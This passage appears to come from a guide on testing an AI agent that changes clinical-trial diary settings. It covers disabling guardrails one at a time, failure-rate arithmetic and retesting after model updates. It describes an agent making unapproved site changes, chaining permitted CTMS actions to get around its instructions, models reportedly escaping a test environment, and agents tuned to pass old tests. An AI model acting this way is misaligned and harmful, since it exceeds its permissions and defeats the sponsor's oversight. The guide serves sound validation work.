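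The team also has to decide what counts as a failure before testing starts. If it counts only wrong changes to the diary's settings, an agent that leaves the settings alone but sends 12 false emails will pass every time.

### Tests with a guardrail switched off

If all the guardrails are on and no unapproved site changes occur, the team knows the whole arrangement worked, but not whether the agent made good choices or the approval rule blocked hundreds of bad ones. The team can find out by switching off one guardrail at a time.

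| Switched off in the test copy | What the team can learn |
|---|---|
| The approval rule | How often the agent tries to change an unapproved site |
| The ban on publishing | Whether the agent publishes drafts when its instruction was only to prepare them |
| The human approval step | Whether the coded rules are enough without a reviewer |
| The agent's log | Whether the system stops work that it cannot record |

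Suppose that with the approval rule off, the agent changes an unapproved site in 30 of 300 runs, or 10%. With the rule on, it never succeeds. The complete system passes because the rule blocks these changes, so if someone later disables the rule or adds an import function that bypasses it, about one amendment in ten could go wrong. The team should probably fix the agent as well.

Testing the parts separately can also support a stronger claim. The team can send 3,000 different forbidden requests straight to the approval rule, without using the agent at all. If the rule blocks every one, its failure rate is probably no more than 0.1%. Combined with the agent's 10% error rate, this suggests a wrong change in about one run in 10,000:

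0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

To show the same thing by running the whole system, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs. But the multiplication is valid only if the rule is no more likely to fail when the agent is wrong. If the agent misreads a letter and the error also ends up in the approval record, the same mistake makes the rule fail, and the multiplication is too optimistic. The team should therefore include sites with false approval records in the forbidden requests, and expect the rule to let those requests through.

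Burugupalli and colleagues advise treating a test with weakened safeguards as a separate use of the system, with its own risks. They also ask whether an agent that keeps pursuing its goal can combine several permitted actions to get around its instructions. For example, an agent that cannot change the diary directly might mark the amendment as implemented in the CTMS, which would cause the integration software to change the diary.

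The test copy must be isolated, with no route to participants' phones, no live passwords and no open internet connection. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised another company, so the sponsor should check this isolation before every test in which it removes a guardrail.

### When the supplier changes the model

The 12 waiting sites in the example amendment may receive their approvals over several months, and the supplier might replace the language model behind the agent during that time. The agent that prepares the change for the 29th site could then behave differently from the one the sponsor tested for the first 28, even though its name and screens are the same.

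The team can keep its test results for the approval rule and account permissions if the update leaves that software, the agent's tools and the records unchanged. The 300 runs do not validate the new model, because they measured the old one. The new model may be better on average and still misread a kind of letter that the old one handled correctly. The team may also need to repeat its tests of human reviewers if the new model writes smoother explanations that make its mistakes harder to spot.

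Burugupalli and colleagues would reuse evidence only if the tested system closely matches the new one in configuration, data, permissions and pass marks. In their worked cases, the team tests again after any material change to the model, prompts, tools or intended use. Under the draft Annex 22, manufacturers would also be expected to assess every change and justify any decision not to retest. Neither source makes clear how large a change must be to require a full set of tests.

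A quick check after an update can miss a serious decline. Suppose the old model almost never failed and the new one fails in 2% of runs. Fifty new runs have a 36% chance of showing no failures. With 300 runs that chance is only 0.2%, so the team should keep the original test cases and rerun all of them. It should also add cases from any mistakes it has found since, because a supplier or engineer may have tuned the agent to pass the old ones.

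The sponsor can ask the supplier in its contract to keep the model version fixed, give notice before any change, and offer the new version in a test copy first. Suppliers eventually retire old models, and a trial can last for years, so most sponsors will have to retest at some point. If the supplier makes an urgent security change overnight, the sponsor can suspend the agent's write access until the tests pass and have a data manager configure the remaining sites by hand in the meantime.
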